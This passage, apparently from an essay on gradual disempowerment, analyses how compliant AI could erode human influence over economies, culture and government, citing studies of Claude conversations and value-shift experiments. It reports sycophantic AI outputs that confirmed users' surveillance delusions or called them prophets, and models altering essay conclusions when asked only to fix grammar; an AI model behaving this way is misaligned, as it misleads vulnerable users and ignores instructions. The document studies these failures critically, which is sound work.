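| | Rival keeps its staff | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| This shop keeps its staff | $0 | −$30 |
| This shop automates | +$10 | −$20 |

Each shop is $10 better off automating, whatever its rival does, so both automate and lose $20 per job. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

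The general model has *N* firms, and automation gets harder as a firm automates more of its jobs. A firm's profit per job, compared with a world where nobody automates, is

*sa* − *ℓā* − *ka*²/2.

Here *a* is the share of its jobs that the firm automates, *ā* is the average share across all firms, *s* is the wage saved minus the cost of the AI system, *ℓ* is the spending that the industry loses per automated job, and *k* measures how quickly automation gets harder. A firm bears only 1/*N* of the loss it causes, so it automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its jobs. If the firms could decide together, they would choose (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

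In one of the paper's illustrations, seven firms can replace workers with AI that costs 30 per cent of the wage. Workers spend half their income in the industry, and those who are replaced recover 30 per cent of their lost pay. With the wage and *k* both set to 1, each firm automates 65 per cent of its jobs, although all seven would earn the highest profit if each automated only 35 per cent. Workers' total income falls to about 55 per cent of its original level, compared with about 76 per cent if every firm had stopped at 35 per cent. The owners get roughly a quarter of the gain they could have had.

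More competition makes the problem worse, because each firm bears a smaller part of the loss its automation causes. AI that produces more per job also makes it worse, because every firm tries to take customers from the others and none succeeds. A universal basic income leaves the incentive to automate unchanged, because people receive the payment whether or not they are replaced. Giving workers a share of profits reduces the problem. In the basic model, taxing each automated job by the amount it costs other firms eliminates it. In the seven-firm example, that tax would be 30 per cent of a wage.

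The model assumes one industry, one period and identical firms whose owners spend none of their profits in the industry. The last assumption looks doubtful, but if the owners spent half their profits there, the seven firms would still automate 61 per cent of their jobs. The assumption about replaced workers matters much more. If they found better-paid jobs, automation would increase every firm's sales, and firms would automate too little.

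The model also covers only a single industry, where this effect should be small. Car workers spend little of their pay on cars, so a car maker that dismisses them barely affects its own industry's sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that the problem would be larger with many industries, because layoffs in one would reduce spending in all of them. This is true of workers' spending, but owners also invest, and their investment could keep total demand high while changing what the economy produces. Workers would then lose influence over production even if owners lost nothing, so gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on the model's prediction about profits.

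### Why compliant systems would not stop the process

Suppose the owners of the town's two shops each ask a compliant AI system whether to replace their staff. An honest system would say yes, and could add that both shops will be poorer if both automate. The owners already know this, but each still makes more money by automating, whatever the other decides. Once both have automated, either owner can tell her system to stop, and it will, but rehiring her staff would cost her another $10 per job.

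Requiring AI systems to be harmless does little to prevent gradual disempowerment, because the requirement has to allow ordinary competitive losses. A system that refused to help with lawful redundancies would be overruling its principal on a business decision, and the principal could buy a different system. A court could deal with firms whose AI systems lied about costs or broke employment law, but in this case every firm can show that it followed good advice.

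An agreement among thousands of firms would be hard to enforce because each would gain by breaking it and, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out, rivals can't readily observe how much of its work a firm has automated. Competition law might also forbid the agreement. An effective limit, such as their tax, would therefore have to come from a body with authority over all the firms.

### What firms had delegated by late 2026

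Anthropic is probably among the firms that delegate the most work to AI. Claude writes about 90 per cent of its code, according to the company's October filing for a stock market listing, as reported in *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (Ducellier, 2026). Claude also led 26 per cent of the company's research and development on its models in August, up from almost nothing in February, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026). "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general request, under human supervision. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at the company.

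People give up less authority when an AI system writes code to their plan than when it chooses the plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions with Claude between October 2025 and April 2026. People typically made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. That division may not last. Anthropic also tested Claude against its own researchers on choosing the next step at difficult points in a project, and Claude's score rose from 51 to 64 per cent in five months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

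AI systems have improved quickly at ordinary paid work too. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Users are also delegating consequential tasks, which independent researchers found in more than half of about 250,000 conversations with Claude, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026).

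The labour market has changed much less. US unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, although payrolls shrank by 6,000 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). Employers cited AI in 10 per cent of job cuts in February, but Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) notes that some people suspect companies of blaming AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy cites a 2026 working paper in which eight in ten senior executives said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their organisations.

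Some evidence points the other way. In research described by MIT Sloan, the economist Schmidt and three colleagues found that firms using AI grew faster than others. Well-paid jobs with high exposure to AI increased their share of employment by about 3 per cent over five years. But any five-year period ending by 2026 began before ChatGPT's release, so this increase is weak evidence about the effects of systems that can complete whole projects.

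In *Humans in the Loop*, Armstrong and Shah (2026) report on their MIT group's study of more than twenty companies in health care, finance, retail and manufacturing over roughly the first three years of generative AI. The group found no significant layoffs linked to the technology, but where companies used the tools, employees did less of a task themselves and supervised more of it. For example, lawyers reviewed clauses that software had found, and some customer service staff oversaw a bot's conversations with customers.

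Two smaller findings are relevant to control. Companies that had at first built their own AI tools increasingly bought them from vendors, and felt less need to develop in-house expertise. Some AI functions also arrived inside software that companies already used, so neither the companies nor their workers had chosen to adopt them. This conflicts with the assumption that somebody requests every delegation.

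Armstrong and Shah studied mostly established firms, which change slowly, and they say their findings imply nothing about the next three years. They also stress how much freedom employers have in designing these jobs. A supervisor with time, knowledge and the power to intervene may have more control than she did when she did the task herself. Another may approve a hundred outputs an hour, with little time to check each one. Both count as employed, so we can't tell from the unemployment rate which kind of supervision is becoming more common.

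The same evidence does suggest that mass displacement has not happened so far. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their trap requires more displacement than anyone has yet seen. The evidence is a weaker guide to the future, because in Korinek and Suh's model wages look healthy shortly before they collapse, and equally healthy in the scenarios where they never do. Labour's share of income would be a better early indicator, since in the table above it falls from 91 to 66 per cent while the wage is still rising.

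### Whether people keep control as owners

Even if wages collapse, people might keep control of the economy because they own it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that human labour may become worthless. It argues that the case for economic disempowerment is unconvincing as stated because some people would still earn a large income from their capital, though it acknowledges that they would be a small fraction of humanity.

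*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes a related argument from another essay. If everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser, everyone earns the same return, and each family keeps its present share of the world's wealth indefinitely. This would freeze inequality, but people as a whole would still own everything.

Millidge (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, thinks those shares would shrink. He compares humanity to the landed aristocracies of the Industrial Revolution. They began with control of the political system and most of the capital, but lost their dominance within one or two centuries. Much of the growth came from new forms of capital, such as factories and railways. To keep their share, landowners would have had to invest in nearly all the new industries, but many successful firms needed little outside money after their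 first factory or mine.

If the economy doubles and newcomers capture half of the growth, the original owners' share falls from 100 to 75 per cent. If the same thing happens at each doubling, their share falls to about 24 per cent after five doublings. That would take about 21 years in Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, which grows by 18 per cent a year. If newcomers captured only 1 per cent of the growth, the original owners' share would take 138 doublings to halve.

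The comparison has a serious weakness because the aristocrats lost their position to other people, whereas a compliant AI system that runs a factory for its principal owns none of it. If existing investors miss the next great industry, its human founders will get rich, and humans will still own 100 per cent of the economy. Millidge's argument about dilution works only if AI systems accumulate their own capital. He accepts that firms have little economic reason to build such systems, and he proposes preventing them from arising.

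England's history also complicates the parallel. Nairn's *Landed England* reviews a history in which Thompson set out to explain why a social order based on landed estates "survived far into an age" in which its economic superiority had gone. A class can evidently keep some power long after losing the wealth that supported it. This is mildly encouraging for people who expect to lose their economic importance, though the landed order eventually ended.

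Another of Millidge's reasons holds even if AI systems are compliant. Shareholders already have less real authority than managers, and an investor who owns a small share of several hundred companies has little reason to study any one of them. If AI systems manage the companies, shareholders will understand them even less.

Shareholders' own AI systems could make up for this by telling them which companies deserve their attention. This seems to me the best reply to Millidge, but it works only when owners can act without losing money. If owners tell their company to keep its human staff while its rivals automate, the company loses business and the owners lose capital, so better information doesn't free them from competitive pressure.

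The number of owners matters as well. One reader replying to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong noted that 7 per cent of US tax returns include rental income and that most of the people who file them couldn't live on it. The kind of property also matters. In *Property and Political Power*, Claassen (2021) argues that property gives its owner political power only if she can invest it at her own discretion. A family home or a pension that somebody else invests gives her little such power.

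Redistribution could replace lost wages without replacing all the influence that came with them. If half of national income reached households as a basic income, shops would still have to stock what people wanted. But recipients would have little say over which power stations, laboratories and data centres companies built, and their income would last only as long as the government was willing to pay it.

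Much of this dispute therefore rests on a few assumptions. If machines leave enough tasks to people, wages continue and nobody has to rely on ownership. If they don't, the outcome depends on whether the law lets AI systems hold property and how many people own capital they can direct themselves. Where AI systems can't own anything and most families have a substantial stake, people could lose their jobs and still steer the economy, as far as competition allows any owner to. If a small minority owns nearly everything, humanity will still own the economy, but most people will have almost no say in it.

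## Culture and personal judgement

Owners and shoppers can steer an economy only towards what they want, and they pick up most of their wants from other people, such as parents, friends, teachers and journalists. If AI systems take over much of the role of shaping those wants, people could keep their incomes and votes but lose influence over how they use them.

### Ideas that need people less

Researchers who study cultural evolution treat beliefs, customs and stories as variants that people copy, alter and drop. *Memetic Capture* (2026) notes that variants that harm the people who hold them tend to disappear when they undermine the communities that sustain them. For example, a sect that forbids its members to work or have children has to recruit quickly to survive.

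Suppose an idea is so appealing that each healthy believer would pass it on to 1.2 new people. It also makes believers poor or ill, so they manage only 70 per cent of that, or 0.84 people each, and the idea dies out. Now suppose AI systems do half of the passing on, through the articles, videos and conversations they produce. The idea can't make them ill, so their half continues at the full rate. The average number of new believers for each old one becomes

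0.5 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.02,

and the idea spreads, although it is no more appealing and no less harmful than before. In this example, the change comes once AI systems do about 44 per cent of the passing on.

The figures are invented, and the limit has never been strict, since smoking and duelling both flourished for centuries. But even *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which criticises much of the case made by Kulveit and colleagues, accepts that culture has so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. It also accepts that this constraint will disappear if AI makes human labour obsolete.

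*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) summarises an argument by Brinkmann and colleagues that intelligent machines are changing how cultural variants arise, how they spread and which of them survive. AI systems produce new variants, from game strategies to scientific results. Chatbots pass them on, and recommender systems influence whom people learn from. The title of *Memetic Capture* refers to a possible end state in which AI agents have displaced the human ways of producing, choosing and disputing culture, culture no longer mainly serves people, and people can't recognise that this has happened. The last condition makes the definition hard to apply, because it would not be met if people could confirm that the other two were.

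People still choose which AI systems to use, and Han and colleagues point out that their preferences shape how the systems behave. According to *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), people must also be able to learn a machine's discovery and see that it works before they adopt it, which has rarely happened outside domains such as board games. This requirement limits the spread of alien ideas, but it has less effect on familiar ideas that AI systems merely repeat more often than people would.

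*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* also objects that such paths to disempowerment still rely on misaligned AI. Compliance would help, since a compliant system would refuse to recruit for a suicide cult. The cultural argument therefore depends on ideas that cause harm across many articles or conversations, none of which does noticeable damage on its own.

### Four honest favours

Suppose a housing association asks its tenants whether to sell the community hall and spend the money on new boilers. One tenant asks her AI assistant to summarize the proposal. The summary is accurate and begins with the costs, which are the easiest part to state. She then asks for a draft reply and gets a clear letter about heating bills. She had meant to mention that her mother's funeral tea was held in the hall, but it doesn't seem to fit. The board's AI system reads all the letters and recommends the option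 most of them support. After the sale, she tells her assistant that she misses the hall, and it replies, truthfully, that many people feel this way and that the feeling usually fades.

She asked for the summary, the draft and the comfort, and the board asked for the recommendation. All four were honest. But the next time the association proposes to sell something, she may think first of the heating bills.

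This kind of change would affect how people judge every later delegation. The audit described earlier, which gave missed repairs far more weight than lost staff skill, scored one delegation at 5, while tenants who cared equally about both scored it at −4. If years of summaries and drafts that emphasise repairs lead the tenants to adopt the audit's weights, they will also score it at 5 and stop objecting, although the staff will have lost just as much skill.

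People can change their values without losing anything, and few would want to be held to the ones they had at fifteen. A reasonable test is whether the tenant would endorse the change if she understood how it came about. She might if the letters had taught her how many of her neighbours couldn't afford heating, but she might not if her values had changed only because costs always came at the top of the page. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that users who treat a model's output as neutral information may take on values that come from its training and its maker's decisions. An honest model can still have this effect, because even an accurate summary has to put something first.

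### What 1.5 million conversations contained

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of such influence in practice. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, and their two co-authors had helped write the original paper on gradual disempowerment.

In the study's terms, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the study mainly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning features of a conversation that could lead to one of these results. A small Claude model filtered out conversations of little relevance, such as purely technical work, and a larger one graded the rest as none, mild,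 moderate or severe. Its grades were within one level of a human's more than 95 per cent of the time, a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

The kinds of potential differ in how far a compliant system could produce them:

| Potential for | Typical conversation | Could a compliant system do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The system confirms a user's false or unprovable belief | Mostly not, because it would have to assert things it had no grounds to believe |
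| Value judgement distortion | The user asks who is in the wrong, and the system gives a verdict | Yes, if the verdict is sincere and admits that it has heard only one side |
| Action distortion | The user asks for a message or a plan and carries it out unchanged | Yes, unless the message or plan would harm somebody |

Severe potential for reality distortion was the most common of the three severe forms, occurring in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two each occurred in between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion.

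Moderate or severe disempowerment potential of any kind was much more common in personal matters. It appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent of those on health or on society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent in software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of all use.

The most alarming conversations provide little evidence about compliant systems, because the flattery in them breaks the requirement of honesty. In some, Claude told users over dozens of exchanges that their suspicions of surveillance were "CONFIRMED", or agreed that they were prophets. This kind of flattery was the most common mechanism of reality distortion.

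Developers also seem able to reduce sycophancy, or excessive agreeableness. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that users sought advice on what to do in their own lives in about 6 per cent of a million conversations from March and April. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of these and in 25 per cent of those about relationships. Anthropic then trained newer models on artificial relationship problems similar to those that had led to sycophancy. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor, though other changes between the two models may have contributed.

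Writing messages on request is a much closer example of disempowerment through acceptable actions. Some users asked 50 or 100 times in one conversation for the exact words to send to a romantic interest, including emojis and how long to wait before replying. Others asked for break-up messages, interview answers or words for a family quarrel. A few of the scripts included tactics for manipulating the recipient, which a harmless system would leave out, but the rest only gave users what they had asked for.

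Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential distortions had actually occurred. They found actualised action distortion in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or roughly 270 of the 1.5 million. Typically, someone had sent a message that Claude drafted and then regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". Actualised reality distortion was more common, at 0.048 per cent, and they detected no actualised distortion of value judgements. These figures are probably underestimates, because the method could only count people who returned to the same conversation and showed what had happened.

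The measure also misses the cases that matter most for gradual disempowerment. A man who says "it wasn't me" still knows roughly what he would have written himself, so he has kept his own standard. If his standard had moved towards the system's, he would have been pleased with the message and the researchers would not have counted his case.

### Approval and training

In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down, those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was also above average when users had actually adopted false beliefs, but it was well below average when they had acted against their values or accepted a judgement that wasn't theirs, presumably because regret was one of the signs used to identify these cases.

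This could matter for how the next systems behave, because developers often train assistants using a preference model, which scores answers by how much people would prefer them. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which together come close to three of the four requirements. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering answers, such as a flat verdict on a moral question the user had handed over. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 answers to each, and the preference model picked the best from larger and larger samples of them. The share of disempowering answers among its picks hardly changed as the samples grew, though it should have fallen if the model discouraged disempowerment. The model sometimes picked a disempowering answer when it could have picked another, but it did not favour them overall.

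So training for these three qualities doesn't automatically protect a user's own judgement. The result is only suggestive, because the researchers chose difficult prompts and the AI grader was inconsistent. Given two answers with identical advice, it sometimes passed only the one that added a phrase like "but you know best". It is also debatable whether a direct answer to a direct question should count against a system, since many people who ask whether they behaved badly would like to be told.

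In the same sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, disempowerment potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. Conversations about personal matters also became more common, but this explains at most part of the rise, since the rate increased within those subjects too. Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 came out at about the time of the rise, but it continued over several months, and a new model alone would more likely have caused a sudden jump. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. It's also possible that people with technical complaints stopped sending ratings as the models made fewer obvious mistakes, so personal conversations made up more of the sample. Sharma and colleagues couldn't separate these causes, so the trend is weak evidence that AI use is becoming more disempowering.

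### Experiments on what people value

Experiments can show what users would have thought without the AI system, which transcripts can't. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) is the closest test of a compliant system. It asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas that other people had described, and to fill in a questionnaire about values after each one. For the second dilemma, three groups talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the models to help people think, without recommending anything or promoting any value. A fourth group read a fixed text that the same models had helped to produce.

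The conversations moved people's priorities towards their own interests and away from their ties to others, mainly because people gave more weight to values such as achievement. Compared with the group that only read, the shift was 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. All three models moved people in nearly the same direction. By the third dilemma, which everyone faced without AI, the difference had almost disappeared.

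The shift's short duration is reassuring about a single conversation, but less so about a person who consults a system before every important decision, because the shift can affect each decision if it lasts until she makes it. Rahman and colleagues didn't test whether repeated conversations have a permanent effect, and they found no sign that participants' values or advice became more alike.

Effects are larger and last longer when the system is set up to persuade. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people discussed immoral acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their judgements. When it argued for leniency, average ratings of how immoral the acts were fell from 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings did not change after conversations on unrelated topics.

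Similarly, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found that a slanted writing assistant shifted its users' opinions as well as their essays. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes later experiments with 2,582 people, in which an assistant that completed the writer's sentences had more influence than the same suggestions in a static text, and warnings did not reduce the effect. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, opinions shifted by almost half a point on a five-point scale, even among people who accepted none of the suggestions.

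These assistants were deliberately biased, and a system that secretly pushes its user towards an opinion isn't honest. The experiments show how much influence a conversation or a half-finished sentence can have, but they don't show that a system without an agenda would influence people this way.

### Requested drafts and the range of opinion

AI systems that draft text on request can change what readers see without having a hidden agenda. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs on political questions. An AI model then wrote another version of each paragraph from the person's rating, notes or paragraph, and the writers could edit it until it reflected their view. They made changes only 23 per cent of the time, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63 per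 cent of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better.

Readers who didn't know that AI was involved rated the same writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident with AI than without it, on scales from 0 to 100. The writers also seemed more alike on 22 of 29 measures. Most writers said they wouldn't want to appear more extreme, but a warning that this might happen made no reliable difference to what they edited or chose.

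In a follow-up study, Röttger and colleagues had the model write several versions and selected the one least likely to misstate how strongly the writer felt. This cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers preferred the AI version in 49 per cent of cases, down from 59, probably because the method also made them sound less clear and sure of themselves. A company that sells writing assistants therefore has little reason to use this method.

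An inspector would struggle to object to any one of these paragraphs, since the person whose name is on it has read and approved it. Writers who had sounded least sure of themselves also benefited. Their writing gained far more confidence than that of people who already sounded sure, so a tenant who writes badly might at last get the board to listen.

When people leave the argument itself to an AI system, the arguments they present may become less varied. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared 1,039 short essays from New York Times debates with essays on the same questions by five leading models. Within a debate, 65.3 per cent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4 per cent of the models'. When asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping the hygiene that prevents disease and giving up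 the neurotic part. Two of the nine human writers argued much the same, while others wrote about religious purification, cultural differences and the futility of trying to control suburban life.

Asking for variety helped, but a typical model still found only about half of the arguments people had made. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the newspaper invited its contributors and had good reason to pick people who would disagree. Evidence from people who write with AI is more mixed. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) describes an analysis of 880,000 texts that had become simpler and more uniform in style while their core content stayed the same. It also cites an experiment in which ideas from a model made individual stories better but more alike. This resembles the case of the hundred housing associations, where each gained from a choice that left the others slightly worse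 off.

How people use a language model seems to matter a great deal. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a language model. Those who had it write much of the essay took a neutral position 68.9 per cent more often than people without AI. They also felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with them. Those who used the model only for information or advice wrote much like people without it. Participants chose how heavily to use the model, so the heavy users may already have cared less about the question.

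This looks inconsistent with the finding that AI makes writers seem more extreme. The results probably differ because the British writers had given the model an opinion to express, while many of the heavy users hadn't. If so, AI help makes firm opinions sound firmer, but produces a polite compromise when the writer hasn't supplied an opinion.

Abdulhai and colleagues also found that models asked only to correct grammar sometimes changed an essay's conclusion. That is a failure to follow instructions, so it falls outside this report's topic. Their study of scientific reviewing is more relevant. A detection program classed about 21 per cent of the reviews for a major AI conference in 2026 as AI-generated, although the conference forbade such reviews. On papers that had both kinds of review, the AI-generated ones had higher scores and focused less on clarity and significance and more on whether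 others could reproduce the work or apply it at scale. Those may be good criteria, but researchers write papers to satisfy reviewers, so a field could change its standards for good work without debating the change.

### Books, doctors and other authorities

People have always taken opinions from books, priests, doctors and newspapers, and it would be odd to call every patient who defers to a doctor disempowered. Sharma and colleagues count deference as disempowerment only if it leads to false beliefs, value judgements that aren't the person's own, or actions that conflict with the person's values. They also don't count the loss of a skill such as navigating by the stars, if satellite navigation gets people where they want to go. By this standard, a tenant who lets a system write all her letters isn't disempowered as long as they express what she means.

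This seems right for individuals, but the cultural argument is about a whole population. At that scale, it matters that the older authorities disagreed with one another and had to live among the people they advised. AI models from competing companies are less independent than they look, so someone who asks a second chatbot may not get much of a second opinion. The three models in the experiment on values moved people in the same direction, the three in the British writing study distorted their users' opinions in similar directions, and five models shared the same view of cleanliness.

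People in the past didn't always hear varied moral views either. A medieval villager might have heard moral instruction from one priest all his life, and would probably have found even five fairly similar chatbots surprisingly varied in their opinions. Some present-day users have fewer alternatives than he did. Anthropic found that some people had turned to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, and for them the realistic alternative is no advice.

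Anthropic also acknowledges that it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom the users would otherwise have asked. A man who asks Claude about his marriage instead of his brother may well get better advice. But if a million men do the same, advice from a handful of models replaces the opinions of a million brothers.

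## Government, and how the three domains affect one another

People who have lost their wages and take most of their opinions from a few AI models can still vote a government out. Between elections, a government needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices, serve in its army and obey the law when nobody is watching. According to the political argument for gradual disempowerment, these needs restrain governments at least as much as elections do. Compliant AI systems could remove them one by one, lawfully and at the government's request, while elections continue.

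### What governments need from their citizens

David Duvenaud told Wiblin that Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because those states needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. In his account, countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built more productive economies and better armies than their rivals.

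States have often mistreated people they needed. Tsarist Russia needed its serfs for farming and fighting, and treated them appallingly. Need seems to protect people only if they can act together to withhold what the state wants. Many British taxpayers did this in 1990, after Margaret Thatcher's government replaced a local property tax with the poll tax, a flat charge on each adult. Millions didn't pay, councils struggled to pursue them, cases piled up in the magistrates' courts, and the next prime minister abolished the tax. Thatcher had won an election with the poll tax in her manifesto, so in this case refusing to pay achieved something that voting had not.

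A government may even gain from having citizens who can resist it. *The Emergence of Weak, Despotic and Inclusive States* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2017) models a contest between a state's rulers and civil society. In the model, states develop the greatest capacity when they remain in competition with their citizens rather than dominating them. If this is right, a ruler who wants a strong state has a selfish reason not to crush society. That reason would weaken if AI could supply the same capacity without society's help.

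The source of a government's money could affect whom it listens to. Suppose a government raises £100 billion a year, of which £70 billion comes from taxes on what ordinary people earn and spend. If people who owe a fifth of those taxes refuse to pay, the government loses £14 billion and probably has to negotiate. Now suppose AI has replaced most paid work, and the same government collects £10 billion from ordinary people and £90 billion from a few companies that own AI systems. If ordinary people again withhold a fifth of their taxes, the government loses £2 billion. If the largest company pays £30 billion and threatens to move abroad, the government will listen to the company first.

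### Automating one office at a time

If Britain had collected the poll tax with a compliant AI system, the system would have matched names to addresses, sent every reminder on time and prepared the court papers without mistakes. Magistrates would have approved the orders, employers would have deducted the money from wages, and the protest against the tax could have failed within months. Each letter would have been truthful and each deduction lawful. A harmless system might have refused to leave a family without food, but it would have had no reason to spare people who could afford to pay.

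Usually this would be an improvement. Honest taxpayers lose money when others evade tax, and few people would defend lost paperwork as a check on government. But the government would also lose an effective warning that the tax was intolerable.

Officials give warnings too. A civil servant who thinks a new law will cause trouble can say so without being asked, delay it, or resign and explain why. A compliant AI system that drafts the law will answer honestly if the minister asks about the law's faults, but it won't resign. The United Arab Emirates moved towards AI drafting in April 2025, when its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help write laws, track their effects and suggest amendments. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster.

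In May 2025 the British government reported on a trial of Consult, an AI tool that had sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. The tool proposed themes, officials checked and refined them, and the tool then sorted the responses by theme. Its results were close to those officials reached by hand. The people who wrote in may well have benefited, because officials skim when they are tired. But an official who reads 2,000 responses also learns how angry the writers are, and might still be quoting one of them to ministers years later.

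Neither government took anyone's vote away, and both kept people in charge of the final decision. These cases show that governments have begun to delegate drafting laws and reading public opinion to AI, but not that citizens in either country have lost influence as a result.

Soldiers and police are a harder case, because a state that loses their cooperation may fall. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post, suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that states may come to depend less on taxes from a broad base of workers. The concern about orders largely doesn't apply if AI systems are compliant, because a harmless system would refuse to fire on a peaceful crowd, and might do so more reliably than frightened young conscripts.

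Milder enforcement is still a problem if it is automated. If protesters block forty roads and the police have only enough officers to clear ten, the government has to tolerate some of the blockades or talk to the organizers. With automated enforcement, it could send every protester a correct and moderate fine within the hour. Each fine would be lawful and do no serious harm, but together the fines would make civil disobedience too expensive for most people.

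Duvenaud doubts that voters will be able to vote for what they want, even if they can still dismiss the people who give the orders. He expects politicians to rely on AI advisers until they become "passthroughs" for the AI, though he thinks voters may at first feel better represented. He predicts that every party will later promise to keep people in charge, then find no workable way to do so because of competition with other countries. He may be underestimating voters, who have often made governments accept expensive rules on safety, pensions and pollution. But for most of that time they could also go on strike, so it is hard to say how many of those rules they won with votes alone.

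### What oil-funded states can tell us

Some governments already get much of their money without taxing their people heavily. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested whether this makes them less democratic, using data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He measured a state's reliance on oil as the value of its fuel exports relative to its GDP, and controlled for other possible explanations, including the influence of Islam.

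Oil exports were strongly associated with authoritarian rule, including outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar association, but exports of other commodities did not. This may be because mines and oil wells employ few people and pay much of their revenue to the state, while farms employ many people and their revenue goes mostly to private owners. An economy run by AI systems could resemble mines and oil wells in both respects if the state taxed it heavily.

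Ross considered three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people make fewer demands on them. They can also pay for more internal security. And growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually lead to democracy. Developing World Politics' *the paradox of plenty and democracy* (2012) says he found at least tentative support for these mechanisms. It also reports Michael Watts's objection that many of the effects come from centralisation rather than from oil itself.

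The link between taxes and accountability is the most relevant to AI, and scholars disagree about it. Laurie Brand found that pressure for political representation in Jordan grew after foreign aid and remittances fell in the 1980s. John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, saw little evidence that taxation in the Middle East had ever led people to demand that governments account for how they spent the money. In his view, harsh taxes had caused revolts there but no pressure for democracy.

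Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, also disputed the main finding. Comparing Saudi Arabia with Denmark can't easily separate the effect of oil from the countries' other differences. Haber and Menaldo therefore followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases from before they had any oil to sell. They also compared changes in resource-rich countries with those in similar countries that lacked resources. Countries that came to rely more on oil and minerals did not become more authoritarian as a result, and many of the tests suggested a slight benefit to democracy.

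Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil wealth did make transitions to democracy less likely from about 1980. Foreign companies had kept much of the profit from oil until governments took control of it in the 1970s. If this is right, the effect depends on who collects the money. A state that takes most of the profit from AI would resemble an oil state after nationalisation, whereas a state that lets the companies keep it may have to worry more about the companies.

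Ross's lists include encouraging exceptions. In 1995, fuel exports were worth about 13 per cent of GDP in Norway, which had been a democracy long before it found oil. Botswana topped the list for other minerals, at 35 per cent, and in 2024 its voters removed the party that had governed since independence. The evidence for an oil curse is mainly about dictatorships that fail to become democracies, so it is less informative about whether an established democracy would decay if it no longer needed its taxpayers.

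But even the richest oil state has to hire clerks, police officers and soldiers. AI could replace many of them too, and no country's history shows what happens when a government needs neither its citizens' money nor their work. Oil states give some reason to worry about governments that don't depend on taxpayers, but they are a weak basis for predicting how democracies with AI will develop.

### Laws with respectable precedents

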